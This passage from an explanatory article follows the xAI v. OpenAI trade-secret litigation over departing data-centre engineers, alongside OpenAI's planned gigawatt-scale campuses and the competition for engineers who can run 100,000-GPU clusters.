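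The higher multiple is the fairer comparison for the full Ohio campus because the Colossus figure includes cooling. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt can supply up to 750,000 American homes, so 8 gigawatts could supply up to six million.

Katti wrote in October that OpenAI had secured "double-digit gigawatts" of new capacity over the past year. The planned capacity in Ohio and Georgia alone adds up to about 11 gigawatts, but neither state's will have power before 2028. For now Ruddarraju has to rely on rented servers and sites that are already running, mainly the first Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI is training its models.

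The pace is demanding too. To finish 8 gigawatts in the six years OpenAI allows, the builders in Ohio would have to add the equivalent of the first Colossus about every six weeks. xAI built that in around four months without waiting for grid power, but the Ohio builders will have to wait for power plants and transmission lines, which take years.

Such a site will also be harder to run. A failure rate per GPU that would interrupt a job on 100,000 GPUs every 26 minutes would interrupt a job on a million about every two and a half minutes. OpenAI and Nvidia are working together to design and test the Ohio data centre, and plan to publish a paper on how to make clusters of this size run longer between interruptions.

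## What the move showed about competition for infrastructure engineers

Ruddarraju was one of several people who left xAI for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. xAI told a federal court that OpenAI was hiring its staff to get xAI's source code and its methods for launching data centres quickly. OpenAI replied that people were leaving xAI for many employers and that it had every right to hire them.

Two other explanations don't depend on who was right in court. Companies may compete for engineers who have run a cluster of 100,000 GPUs as they do for AI researchers, because so few people have done it. Or these engineers may matter less than the lawsuit suggested, because how fast anyone can build depends on money, electricity and chip supplies.

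### xAI's claim

xAI first sued one of its own early engineers, Xuechen Li. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August, accused him of breach of contract, trade secret theft, unlawful computer access and fraud. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), the company alleged that Li sold about $7 million of its shares, quit three days later, and then admitted in writing that he had taken secrets. Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working at OpenAI, which withdrew its job offer. Li's lawyers disclosed that the FBI had searched his home the day before xAI sued and that he was the subject of a criminal investigation. He has invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, as the law firm that wrote Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* reported.

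On 24 September xAI sued OpenAI itself. The suit, as quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI accuses rival OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2025), accused OpenAI of targeting people who knew xAI's "source code and its operational advantages in launching data centers". Besides Li, it focused on Jimmy Fraiture, an engineer who xAI said had copied source code to his own laptop, and an unnamed senior finance executive who, by xAI's account, now had a data-centre job at OpenAI. According to Courthouse News Service, Musk wrote on X that xAI had sent "many warning letters" before suing.

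A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In October xAI rewrote its complaint to describe its secrets in more detail. According to Beck Reed Riden, the new version listed Grok's source code, cluster designs, suppliers' prices, and methods of cabling, power distribution and cooling.

The data-centre part of this is plausible. Magazine articles describe the equipment in Colossus, but it is much harder to find out what xAI paid for it or which cabling plan saved a week. A competitor that knew this could avoid some of xAI's mistakes, and xAI had good reason to think its methods were worth copying because it had built a cluster in 122 days.

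The departures also came close together, and those who left included engineers, infrastructure managers and a finance executive. At a February 2026 hearing, xAI's lawyers asked Lin to consider the "whole gestalt" of the allegations, according to Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*.

### What xAI alleged about Ruddarraju

xAI's first complaint named Ruddarraju. In its reply to paragraph 114, OpenAI (2025) admitted hiring him, Mike Dalton, Sreekanth Pothanis, Hieu Pham and Ethan Knight. It said it did not know enough to confirm the complaint's account of their responsibilities at xAI, and it denied the rest of the paragraph. The next paragraph of the complaint presented the hires as part of a "scheme".

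OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) argued that xAI had accused these five only of joining OpenAI, and had not alleged that any of them took anything or that OpenAI had encouraged them to. It asked the court to delete both paragraphs if the whole case wasn't dismissed. OpenAI wasn't neutral, but xAI's lawyers and the judge could check its description against the complaint. Lin never ruled on the request, because xAI replaced the complaint later that month.

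OpenAI was the only defendant. Lin's later order discusses the conduct of several former employees. Press reports do not name them and give no grounds for attributing any of that conduct to Ruddarraju.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's best evidence was that xAI had also lost people who didn't join OpenAI. In the few months before OpenAI filed its answer, these included xAI's general counsel, another senior lawyer, a founder who led its engineering teams, and the chief executive of X. OpenAI blamed the departures on Musk's management, the working hours and doubts about xAI's future.

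Those reasons come from a competitor defending a lawsuit, but the departures did continue. Fortune reported that half of xAI's 12 founders had left by February 2026, and that two of them announced their exits within about a day of each other.

xAI had hired from competitors too. One founder, Igor Babuschkin, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and others came from Google and Microsoft. In April 2024 Musk called the contest for AI staff the "craziest talent war I've ever seen", as Hetzner (2024) reported. At the time xAI was recruiting engineers from Tesla, Musk's own car company.

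OpenAI also offered innocent explanations for some details that looked suspicious. xAI said that an OpenAI recruiter had sent Li a link to cloud storage the day before he uploaded xAI's code to a personal account. OpenAI replied that the link led to a folder of documents about pay and benefits, and that Li couldn't upload anything to it. It also said it had no contact with the finance executive until several weeks after he left xAI. OpenAI requires new employees to agree not to bring confidential information from previous jobs, although this doesn't show that everyone complied.

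### Why the court dismissed the case

Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026, before either side had to prove anything. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they make the claim plausible, not merely possible. Lin found that xAI had not alleged enough facts to suggest that OpenAI had received its secrets, but she did not decide whether it had. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026).

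The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act required xAI to show that OpenAI had acquired a secret by improper means, or had disclosed or used one without permission. xAI alleged that OpenAI had induced employees to steal. It also argued that OpenAI, as their employer, was responsible for what its new staff did with stolen information. That second argument required the staff to have used the information while working at OpenAI.

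xAI relied mostly on timing to argue inducement. Li and Fraiture were both in touch with the same recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, around the time they allegedly copied files. Lin held that this did not "support a plausible inference that OpenAI encouraged the alleged theft", according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). Recruiters normally talk to candidates, and xAI did not allege that this one had asked for files or made a job depend on them. Tishler wrote in *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) that explicit instructions to bring confidential material would have helped the claim.

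Apple has since made an allegation of this kind in a separate suit against OpenAI. It claims that OpenAI's chief hardware officer, a former Apple executive, told Apple employees to bring designs and prototypes to job interviews, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' secrets. Apple may not be able to prove its claim, but it alleges an instruction from a particular person at OpenAI, and xAI did not.

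The argument about use had a different problem, because Li never worked at OpenAI and so could not have used xAI's code there. Tishler points out that xAI itself had obtained the court order that kept Li out. Fraiture did join OpenAI, on 2 September 2025, but xAI alleged in its first complaint that he had deleted the files before then.

xAI was left with the argument that people who know a competitor's secrets will probably end up using them. Many American courts accept some version of this theory, called inevitable disclosure. California's do not. In 2002 a state appeal court rejected it in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*, reasoning that it would turn a confidentiality agreement into a ban on working for competitors, which California does not allow. Lin followed the same approach. "Mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation," she wrote.

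xAI also claimed unfair competition. In a preliminary opinion before the February hearing, Lin wrote that its complaints about poaching all concerned trade secrets and gave no "other reason why the hiring of those employees was anticompetitive", LexisNexis reported. Hiring several people from a competitor was therefore not enough by itself.

Lin allowed xAI to file a revised complaint. She refused its request for six months to investigate, saying it should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The complaint xAI filed in March added allegations about how OpenAI had questioned recruits on their previous work.

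On 15 June she dismissed that one as well. She wrote that ruling for xAI could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate’s past work", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She also found that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed secrets in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). OpenAI had denied in its answer that Li gave it any such presentation. This time Lin dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot file it again.

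xAI can still appeal, and on 13 July it gave notice that it would take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). On the same day OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs. It accused xAI of suing in bad faith to discourage employees from leaving, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). Losing twice does not prove bad faith. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit reversed an award of costs in another trade secret case because it saw no evidence of an improper motive. There seems to have been no ruling yet on either the appeal or the costs.

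### Whether know-how moves without documents

The lawsuit was mainly about files, but engineers also learn things they don't need to write down. Someone who has kept 100,000 GPUs running has a good idea of which parts fail first and how many spares to keep, and will remember this in the next job. The law can still protect a supplier's confidential price after somebody has memorised it, but general skill belongs to the engineer and is the usual reason for hiring an experienced one.

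xAI's own complaint contained some evidence that its advantage lay in its people. It said the finance executive had described xAI's data-centre operations as its "secret sauce". OpenAI pointed out that in the words xAI quoted, he had been describing the data-centre team. This helped OpenAI's legal argument, since a group of people is not a trade secret. It also makes xAI's anger easier to understand. If the team was the advantage, xAI lost part of it whenever a member left, even if nobody broke the law.

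It is harder to tell how much OpenAI gained. Courts have sometimes treated suspiciously fast progress as a sign that a company used stolen information. In *WeRide v. Huang*, a 2019 case about self-driving cars, a competitor demonstrated advanced driving technology ten weeks after an employee left WeRide. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently in that time, and the court accepted this as part of the evidence for a preliminary injunction, according to Beck Reed Riden.

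OpenAI's data centres have shown no comparable jump. The Georgia site, the first it is designing itself, won't have power until 2028. If OpenAI copies xAI's methods there, outsiders may be more likely to notice than they would with a language model, because they can photograph chillers and batteries from the air.

### Whether OpenAI wanted people from Colossus

OpenAI clearly wanted people who had run xAI's computing. In mid-2024 it hired Kyle Kosic, an xAI founder who had overseen infrastructure there, according to Fortune. A year later it hired Ruddarraju and Dalton, and Brent Mayo has since joined them.

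In its answer, OpenAI called experience in AI a "common sense hiring criteria". It denied targeting the finance executive for what he knew about xAI's data centres, though xAI says OpenAI gave him a job in that area.

Kosic's move counts slightly against xAI's theory because he left before Colossus was running, when xAI had no record-breaking build to copy. OpenAI may simply have wanted people who could do the work, and the public evidence does not show that it also wanted xAI's files.

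### How scarce these engineers are

Few companies had a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in mid-2025, so few people can have had experience of running one. OpenAI could have let its existing staff learn on the job, but mistakes at this scale are expensive. Suppose that a GPU rents for $2 an hour (an assumed price) and that a fault keeps 100,000 of them idle for a week. The lost computing time would be worth

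100,000 GPUs × 168 hours × $2 = $33.6 million.

An engineer who could prevent one such week would be worth a very high salary, so it is plausible that companies bid for infrastructure leaders much as they bid for researchers.

The evidence about pay is thinner. xAI said in its complaint that it had offered Li and Fraiture "millions of dollars" each in cash and shares, and both still accepted offers from OpenAI. OpenAI used those figures to argue that its own generous offers were normal for the market and not a sign that it was paying for secrets. But offers to AI researchers and engineers in 2025 don't show what OpenAI pays Ruddarraju, who had a different kind of job. There seems to be no published figure for his pay.

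Job moves are better evidence of demand for infrastructure staff in particular. OpenAI has hired at least four people from xAI's infrastructure staff: Kosic, Ruddarraju, Dalton and Mayo. It has also lost people, including three leaders of its own computing effort who went to Meta. Bidding between companies could explain these moves, but so could long hours and disagreements with the boss, and people seldom publish the offers they turned down. The moves show that experienced people can easily find another job in the industry, but not how much of the movement is due to money.

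### Whether one leader can speed up a build

Ruddarraju's time at xAI doesn't establish how much difference one engineer makes. xAI had planned a four-month build before he joined. It added the second 100,000 GPUs faster than the first while he was there, but by then it already had the building, the suppliers and experienced crews, so it would be hard to credit the faster pace to any one person.

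His departure doesn't seem to have stopped construction either. A month after he left, Colossus 2 had enough cooling for roughly 110,000 GPUs. Much of that work must have begun while he was still at xAI, so any harm from losing him might have appeared only later.

Engineers can't solve a power shortage alone. xAI could start Colossus early only because it paid for gas turbines, and OpenAI has to wait for its power supply in Ohio, however good its engineers are. Ruddarraju can make more difference once a building has power, by getting its GPUs working sooner and losing less time to faults.

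In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which gave it a way to get a large cluster without recruiting the people who built it. This is strong evidence that a company can buy computing capacity directly, at least when another company has some to rent out. The deal is also a little awkward for xAI, which had told a court that its skill at launching data centres gave it an advantage over competitors and then rented its first one to a competitor. The two positions are compatible, since xAI can rent out a data centre without revealing how it built it.

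A rented data center still needs infrastructure engineers. Engineers had to build Colossus before Anthropic could rent it, and they still have to replace its failed GPUs. A company that rents can leave much of that work to the owner's staff, but OpenAI will have to do more of it itself in Georgia.
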